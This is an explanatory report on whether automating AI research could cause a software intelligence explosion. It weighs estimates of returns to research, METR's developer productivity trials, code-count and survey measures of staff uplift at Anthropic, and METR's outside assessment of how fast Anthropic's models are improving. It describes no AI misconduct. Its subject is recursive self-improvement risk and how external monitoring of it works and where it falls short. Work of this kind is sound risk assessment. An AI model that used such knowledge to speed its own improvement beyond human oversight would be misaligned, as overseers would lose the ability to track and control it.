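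Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that history rules out labour and compute being strong complements. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while human labour grew perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now be so scarce that extra chips would be almost worthless. Companies would also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, and they clearly aren't.

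Davidson accepted this objection to the version that counts compute, but replied that it is weaker against the version that counts near-full-size experiments, because the number of those experiments hasn't grown much. He has a different objection to that version. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If the number of experiments tightly limited algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. One reader answered that each company could still have kept its own number of experiments steady by spending more.

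Greenblatt also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's typical one. He guessed that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better and faster researchers ran out just at the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-full-size version, but not a decisive one, because OpenAI's researchers already complain that they don't have enough chips, whereas the slow company's staff would have more than they could use.

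Davidson guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, so that unlimited labour would speed up research at least 32-fold. He expects weaker limits than in manufacturing because researchers can design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments even if its supply of chips doesn't grow.

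This last point changes the first of Whitfill and Wu's answers. If algorithmic efficiency makes experiments cheaper, compute has effectively fallen in price even faster than chips have. Allowing for this lowered their estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. In the formula above, 0.89 would limit the speedup to about 270-fold, but a σ two standard errors lower would limit it to about 5-fold, and one two standard errors higher would remove the limit. The correction also required them to assume a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, and they used the 2024 estimate, which may consist largely of gains from larger training runs.

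## Can the returns to AI research be estimated?

Even if a company can turn extra AI labour into extra research, the feedback loop continues only if that research improves the AI enough to offset the growing difficulty of further research. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Most published estimates for software lie between about 0.8 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

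### The growth model

Nearly all of the estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe growth in the whole economy:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

A is efficiency, E is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace at which the same researchers make progress.

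The returns to research are r = λ/β. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. Each doubling of efficiency slows the same team to 71% of its earlier pace, and two doublings slow it to 50%. Doubling the team restores the original pace, so one doubling of effort offsets the slowdown from two doublings of efficiency.

While people do the research, effort grows only when a company hires more of them. Now suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips, and efficiency means the amount of research that each chip can do in an hour. Doubling A then doubles E. If c is the number of chips, E = cA, and the equation becomes:

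growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises with every improvement. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady rate. In this fully automated case, r equals the feedback gain.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold using the example of an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two such AIs, which together write two papers a month. What happens next depends on how many papers each later doubling takes. In the table, the number of papers per doubling either triples each time (an r of about 0.63) or rises by half (an r of about 1.7).

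| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months taken | Papers needed, r = 1.7 | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. The doubling times then shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The efficiency of real software must have some limit, so r would have to fall below 1 before then.

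A loop with r below 1 can still be fast for a while. Forethought considers a company whose first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency grows about 30-fold in the first year. With an r of 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes about 5 days.

### Chess engines and other software

When efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates. For example, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. A full statistical fit to the same data gives 0.25.

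Erdil and colleagues' paper was the first serious attempt to estimate r for several kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record how much each update improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results for chess and four other fields.

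| Field | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Authors of papers | 3.5 |

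If the errors in the Stockfish estimate are roughly normal, there is about a 13% chance that the true value exceeds 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate the most weight, although its median estimates for all the other fields are higher. For those fields, the only efficiency data was a single average growth rate over several years. One number can't show whether the growth model fits the field, so the researchers had to combine it with prior assumptions about λ and β.

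Forethought adds a rougher figure for algorithms in general. Each year, the typical algorithm for large datasets became 28% more efficient, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. Forethought then allows for gains that the efficiency data miss, such as better scaffolds and new abilities, and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because historical progress may have depended on a growing supply of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and they are about as large as the differences between the original estimates.

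In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers in each field. Their central estimates all exceeded 1, and the highest was for language models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the range as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

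These studies are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Anson Ho was an author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, which use the same equation and statistical method. Forethought took most of its figures for individual fields from the 2024 paper. If the growth model or the paper counts are misleading, all three sets of estimates are wrong.

### An estimate for OpenAI

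Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort directly, from OpenAI's staffing and computing power. They treated growth in effort as a weighted average of growth in these two inputs. Their figures are continuous yearly growth rates, so 1.1 means that efficiency triples each year.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 1.1 | Estimates for training language models |
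| Growth of compute | 1.3 | OpenAI's yearly spending on compute |
| Growth of labour | 0.85 | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Weight of compute | 0.67 | Compute's share of OpenAI's research spending |

The calculation is:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Each of these inputs could be wrong by enough to change the estimate of r meaningfully. The efficiency figure matches Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, which covered only pre-training, across the whole industry, up to 2023. The other figures describe one company since late 2022. If efficiency has grown faster since 2023, or if later stages of training have added to it, r is too low.

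The compute figure could make r too high. Chips get cheaper, so the amount of computation a company buys usually grows faster than its spending. If each dollar bought 35% more computation every year, compute would have grown at a rate of 1.6 instead of 1.3, and r would be 0.81.

The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, making compute's share 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two figures. Spending shares measure how useful each input is only if OpenAI could buy as much of both as it wanted at the going price. However, r barely depends on the weight, because compute and labour grew at similar rates. It is 0.99 with a weight of 59% and 0.93 with a weight of 75%.

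The weight matters much more for a loop with a fixed supply of chips. Only labour then grows as the AI improves, so only labour's one-third weight feeds back, and the relevant number is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill point out that the same reduction would bring all of their estimates below 1, including those based on papers. The reduction assumes that compute and labour can partly replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu could neither confirm nor rule out.

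The reduction to 0.32 is too large if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. In the most favourable case, every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, so both inputs grow with efficiency and the full 0.96 applies. On these figures, the true value is probably between 0.32 and 0.96, but nobody has measured how far the compute needed for the experiments that matter has fallen.

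Efficiency growth is the least certain of the four inputs, so the next table varies it and holds the other three fixed.

| Growth of efficiency | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | r if only labour feeds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0-fold | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.5-fold | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 1.1 | 3.0-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1.15 | 3.2-fold | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 3.7-fold | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| 1.8 | 6.0-fold | 1.56 | 0.52 |

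The estimate of r therefore moves from just below 1 to just above it if efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and no existing method can tell those two rates apart. Epoch AI's best guess for the whole development process, 10-fold, gives an r of 2. Its 80% interval, from 2-fold to 50-fold, gives values from 0.6 to 3.4. If only labour feeds back, efficiency would have to grow about 33-fold a year for the loop to speed up, which is unlikely but within the interval.

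### How good are the inputs?

Cunningham and colleagues used the same ratio, r, in September 2026 and got exactly 1. They assumed that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year, and the result is exactly 1 because those growth rates are rounded. If the inputs triple, r is 0.83 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold and 1.14 when it grows 3.5-fold. They list a weakness for each quantity they would need to measure.

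| Input | What is available | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | The training compute of models since 2024 is uncertain |
| Researchers | Total staff, growing 2- to 3-fold a year | Many employees aren't researchers |
| Experiment compute | The world's stock of AI chips, growing 3.3-fold a year | Its share of research spending is unknown, and so is the mix of experiments |
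| Compute for AI agents doing research | Nothing | No company publishes it |
| Total research spending | Estimates of compute spending for several companies | There is no series over time, and no price index for a mix of cheaper chips and steady wages |

The missing data on AI agents could soon matter most. Cunningham and colleagues left agents out because their share of spending was probably still small, but a small share can have a large effect if it grows fast. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months corresponds to a continuous rate of about 9 a year. If agents accounted for 5% of research spending while growing that fast, total effort would be growing at 1.5 a year instead of 1.1. An analyst who ignored them would estimate r as 1 instead of 0.73.

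Paper counts credit each field only with its own research, but AI fields borrow heavily from one another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train. Language models depend on this design, which owes a great deal to work on computer vision. Adding all computer vision papers to the count wouldn't solve the problem, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

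Counting only one company's staff and chips leaves out research by universities and competitors. Ho and Whitfill think this omission probably makes the estimate of r too low, since academic research has grown more slowly than OpenAI has. Suppose a quarter of the research behind OpenAI's progress came from outside and grew at 0.3 a year. Total effort would then have grown at about 0.94 instead of 1.15, and r would be 1.17. But Ho and Whitfill note that methods from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because academics can't test them at full scale.

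Estimates depend heavily on what is counted as research effort. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate is about twice as high when they count papers as when they count OpenAI's staff and chips. Erdil and colleagues warn that such differences are common in new fields, where a narrow measure of effort starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster than a broad one.

Estimating r by dividing two growth rates also assumes that efficiency has grown at a constant rate. If its growth is speeding up, effort must be rising by more than is needed to offset ideas getting harder to find, and the ratio understates r. For example, if β is 1 and the growth rate of efficiency had been rising by 20% a year, the OpenAI figures would imply an r of about 1.1 instead of 0.96. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for constant growth weak and suggest that reasoning models may have sped up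 growth. But an uncounted input, such as AI labour, could produce the same speed-up, and counting it would lower r again.

Steady growth also makes it difficult to show that the research caused the progress. Dividing one growth rate by another produces a number whether or not one thing drives the other. In the US data, productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 67 years of data gave only about 3 years' worth of information for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the possibility that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). They still believe research is useful, but they argue that anyone who trusts the estimate of r must already believe, for other reasons, that the right kind of effort was measured.

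### Would AI researchers have the same returns?

All of these estimates are based on human researchers whose numbers grew over years. The fast hypothesis is about AI researchers whose numbers could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years or less. Jones designed his equation for an economy in which both research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, so applying it to such rapid growth is a very long extrapolation.

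One difficulty is that r doesn't determine how much a sudden increase in effort would help. The table compares two fields with the same r.

| | λ = 1, β = 0.67 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Immediate speed-up from ten times the effort | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 79% | 93% |

Progress accelerates in both fields once AI does all of the research, but after three doublings, the doubling time has halved in the first field and fallen by only a fifth in the second. The two fields are hard to tell apart using past data, because research effort and efficiency have grown together. In the second field, each doubling takes almost as long as the last, so ordinary measurement error could hide the acceleration for a long time.

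The equation also places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation by the economist Phil Trammell that limits how much a sudden burst of effort can achieve, but it is harder to estimate.

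Another problem is that the growth model treats better software as increasing the number of researchers but not their ability. Even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would include almost no useful researchers. Nobody knows how many average researchers an AI twice as capable would be worth, or even what "twice as capable" should mean. Ho and Whitfill argue that accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. It could raise r because smarter researchers may be worth far more than extra ones, or lower it because intelligence has probably grown more slowly than effective compute.

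Another problem is that most studies measure how much computation it takes to train a model, but running more AI researchers on the same chips requires models that take less computation to run. The two can fall at similar rates. In image recognition, the computation needed to run a model halved about every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, and the computation needed to train one halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. It is less clear whether this is true of today's language models, since reasoning models use much more computation on each answer.

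A fixed supply of chips could also make ideas run out faster. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers try methods that nobody could test at that scale before, and Forethought suggests this may be why they kept finding easy gains. With the same chips year after year, they would have to keep looking for gains at the same scale. AI agents had rapidly diminishing returns in METR's NanoGPT test, which is consistent with this, though the test involved a small, heavily optimised training program.

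Even an accurate estimate of r would apply only for a time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that returns get worse as software approaches the most efficient design possible. r could stay above 1 for many doublings if that limit is far away, but an r of 1.5 today might produce only a short burst of growth if the limit is close. An estimate based on past research can't show how far away the limit is.

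### While people still do some of the research

When AI does all of the research, r is enough to tell whether a loop speeds up. Until then, progress also depends on how much of the work AI can do. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can't do some tasks however many copies a company runs, so people have to do them.

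Those remaining tasks limit how much AI labour can help. With the values Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour would raise research effort about 6-fold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. The loop therefore keeps accelerating only if efficiency grows fast enough to supply more AI labour and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough to make that labour useful. Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1.

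| Returns | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

In Tadepalli's simulations, both exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. The loop never kept accelerating in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% result leaves the question almost entirely open, and it is optimistic in one respect because the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

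The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli combines their growth with the spread of task lengths to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks. This assumes that the longest tasks follow a simple mathematical pattern, but time horizons are least reliable for those tasks. The estimate also counts a task as automated when AI succeeds at it 50% of the time, which may not be good enough for research that takes a lot of work to check.

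Cunningham and colleagues allow for partial automation by multiplying r by the fraction that one extra ECI point adds to research effort, and by the number of ECI points gained each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which they put at about 6.5. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. If r is 1, each point must therefore add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort, which is the threshold mentioned earlier.

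They estimate the recent return at 9% per point by spreading the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That is below the 15% threshold, but the threshold depends on r.

| r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 8% |

If r were 2, which is well within the published range, the same 9% would mean the loop was already sustaining itself. If the survey result was too high and productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%, and r would have to be more than 3.5 for the loop to sustain itself. In a note on the paper, METR describes the calculation as very loose and a first draft. It considers the effect of better models on the pace of research to be the most uncertain part of the loop.

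## What do measurements of researchers' productivity show?

AI speeds up research mostly by helping researchers, so one way to estimate its effect is to measure how much faster they work with it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others.

### The 2025 trial

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Random assignment, with equal odds, then determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. The 246 jobs took two hours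 on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier field studies found that AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51%. But they counted lines of code or submitted changes, for example, and AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting one task into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring time instead, on a list of tasks fixed before random assignment.

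Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had forecast even larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

The developers thought they had worked at 1.25 times their normal speed, but their actual speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated it by about 50%. We can't correct today's surveys by dividing every answer by 1.5. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and people may judge a tool's effect more accurately once they know the tool well, or less accurately once they have forgotten how long the work took by hand.

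The slowdown finding is now out of date. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, found evidence that five contributed, and noted that many of these were specific to the setting. They didn't claim that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail to help the same developers.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The developers submitted more than 800 tasks.

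| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Original developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

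Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on five of them and by 80% on the other five, so all ten take 11.5 hours instead of 20, a speedup of 1.74 times. The measured speedup falls to 1.5 times if the developer leaves two of the jobs AI helps most out of the trial, and to 1.05 times if the developer leaves out all five.

Some developers also dropped tasks after being randomly assigned a condition they didn't want, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and didn't know how much time to record. A few reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which could bias the result in either direction.

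METR is considering several alternatives. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like real work. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that some use AI for everything and others for nothing, but the people who rely on AI most would be even less likely to join. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially, but it doesn't give a figure. Neither trial included much of what an AI researcher does besides programming.

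### Counting code

Companies have data on thousands of tasks without needing volunteers, and they most often publish figures about code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase.

That share is compatible with very different uplifts. If programming used to take half of an engineer's time, and AI now did 80% of it and its code needed no checking, the engineer would finish the same work in 60% of the time, an uplift of about 1.7. But the share would also be 80% if engineers wrote as much code by hand as before and AI added four lines of little value for each of theirs. The uplift would then be close to one.

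The amount of code is more informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to work out what uplift Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implies. In the simplest version:

U = M^β

U is labour uplift, M is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of time researchers spent on code before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, uplift is 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code and that researchers divide their time sensibly. The result hardly changes if code and other work are moderately good or moderately poor substitutes for each other. It varies much more with β, from 1.9 if code took 30% of researchers' time to 4.3 if it took 70%.

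AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers' changes were an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.83, Anthropic's useful code rose only 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's own best guess for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

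A harder problem is work that nobody would have done without AI. *Anthropic Says Its Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work* (2026) reports that such work made up 27% of AI-assisted tasks in the company's study of its own staff. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a program that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another, and suggests that such code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

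Suppose a researcher used to do 40 hours of essential work a week. AI cuts that to 20 hours, and while experiments run, the researcher spends the other 20 on extras that would have taken 400 hours by hand. All of this would take 440 hours without AI, so the researcher could truthfully report being 11 times as fast. But if each of those 400 hours is worth 5% of an hour of essential work, the week's output is equivalent to 60 hours of essential work, an uplift of 1.5. If each is worth 20%, the uplift is 3.

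### Asking the staff

A survey could ask about value instead of speed. METR (2026) asked technical workers about both, and they typically said that AI had made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, when the first trial was under way and developers using AI were taking longer. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the comparison gives a reason to doubt people's memories.

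Anthropic's surveys have given much larger numbers. Staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold figure from October came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

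Reported gains also depend on how people interpret the question. Redwood Research distinguishes three meanings of a fourfold gain: working four times as fast at everything, having four times as many colleagues (which is worth much less), and needing four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI. When Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold gain, Redwood guessed that the gain in the first sense was about 1.55 times.

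Surveys can also be biased towards low answers. In May 2026, METR criticised one that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate its research. The main question wasn't about speed at all but about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults:

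- Only 16 people responded.
- The lowest answer on offer was a chance of "<50%", which could mean 1% or 49%.
- The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a higher risk level, and a heading described abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up with the five people who had given other answers, but not with those who had given the reassuring one. It then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

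METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Those changes would make a survey fairer, but they wouldn't solve the problem seen in the 2025 trial, where people answered a clear question honestly but incorrectly.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

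Since labour uplift is so hard to measure directly, Cotra tried to infer it from the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models. METR estimates that these models' capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before. In three steps, Cotra concludes that AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold to cause that.

Training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so all the extra growth in effective compute has to come from efficiency. Suppose efficiency used to account for 2 of every 3 points of growth. If total growth doubles from 3 points to 6 and compute still contributes 1, efficiency must contribute 5, so it must grow 2.5 times as fast as before. If efficiency used to account for half the growth, it must grow 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

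This step assumes that capability rises in proportion to the number of times effective compute doubles. It also depends on how fast efficiency was growing before. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold growth in efficiency means efficiency must now grow 2.7 times as fast, while the older estimate of threefold growth means it must grow 3.5 times as fast.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of each. Making efficiency grow 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Redwood uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

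| How much faster efficiency must grow | Labour exponent 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.5 (Cotra) | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9 | 39 |

The table shows the labour uplift needed at the moment progress doubles. Estimates from people who build these models vary nearly as much as the values in the table. Redwood's estimate is about 5.3, and it puts the estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about 8. Anthropic wrote in spring 2026 that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which would be about 40 if that uplift was fourfold.

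If labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, the required uplift can be higher still. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, making efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast would take about 11 times the labour, and with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. But the calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic had twice as much as that trend implied, the 6.3 in the table would fall to 3.1.

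Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from a range of 4 to 9 at the start of the acceleration to about 10 today, and adds that it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

We can check the size of this adjustment with the growth model from the previous section. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and suddenly began to grow 2.5 times as fast. After three months, it would be about 1.5 times as high as on the old trend. If r is 1, keeping up the pace would then take 1.5 times the research effort. Since only labour can supply the extra effort, this would require 1.5 squared, or about 2.3, times the labour.

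| Time since progress doubled | Labour uplift needed, r = 1 | Labour uplift needed, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 14 | 9.4 |
| 6 months | 32 | 14 |

Cotra's tenfold estimate is therefore at the low end for an acceleration that has lasted several months, unless the returns to research are high or the acceleration built up gradually. Either is possible, but the published estimates of the returns, r, are too uncertain to show whether they are high.

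### Does the 12-fold figure confirm the calculation?

Cotra notes that the estimate of about 10 is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. For several reasons, this agreement is much weaker evidence for the two numbers than it would be if independent methods had produced them.

The calculation is too flexible for a match to mean much. Reasonable assumptions can give anything from about 3 to 40, so if staff had reported 5 or 30, some version of the calculation would have matched that too.

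The two numbers probably also measure different things. Cotra's tenfold uplift means that researchers do everything ten times as fast. A quick answer on Slack may mean only that this week's tasks would have taken 12 times as long without AI. In the example of the researcher with many extras, an 11-fold gain in the second sense corresponded to an uplift of between 1.5 and 3.

The methods are also not fully independent. The calculation holds only if AI caused most of the acceleration, and METR considered staff reports when it judged whether AI had. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't tell how much the surveys affected METR's judgment. The poll result was also known before Cotra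 published the estimate, so the calculation didn't predict it.

Earlier surveys offer a fairer test, because we can use Redwood's formula to calculate the pace of progress each self-report implies and compare it with what people believed at the time. The sixfold gain that staff reported with Mythos 5 implies progress at 2.1 times the old pace. Yet Benzinga (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic didn't think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company may have been too cautious, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. For October, the 12-fold figure implies about 2.9 times the old pace before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, which is faster than METR's central estimate but not clearly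 ruled out.

Kwa's formula offers a way to check uplift estimates without relying on benchmarks or opinions. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, a tenfold uplift would require a 100-fold rise in useful code. If useful code had risen 20-fold instead, AI would have to make all their other work five times as fast. A tenfold uplift therefore depends on large gains in reading, planning and judging results, which code counts don't measure. Anthropic could test for these gains by comparing how its researchers divide their time now with how they divided it before AI.

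## What did the outside assessment of Anthropic establish?

Surveys and code counts start with data on individual researchers, which has to be scaled up to a whole company. In autumn 2026, METR instead began by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then tried to work out why. In its 5 November report, METR concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can partly check the first conclusion but can hardly check the second.

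### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's records. The newsletter thezvi reproduces METR's list of those records, which included:

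- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time
- surveys of staff and counts of code
- Anthropic's forecasts for a future model

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October and identified them to METR by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models using the date when most employees got access.

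METR's interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined a few requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. That check could have mattered because a company that moves chips from safety research to capabilities research will improve its models faster without any self-improvement.

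METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

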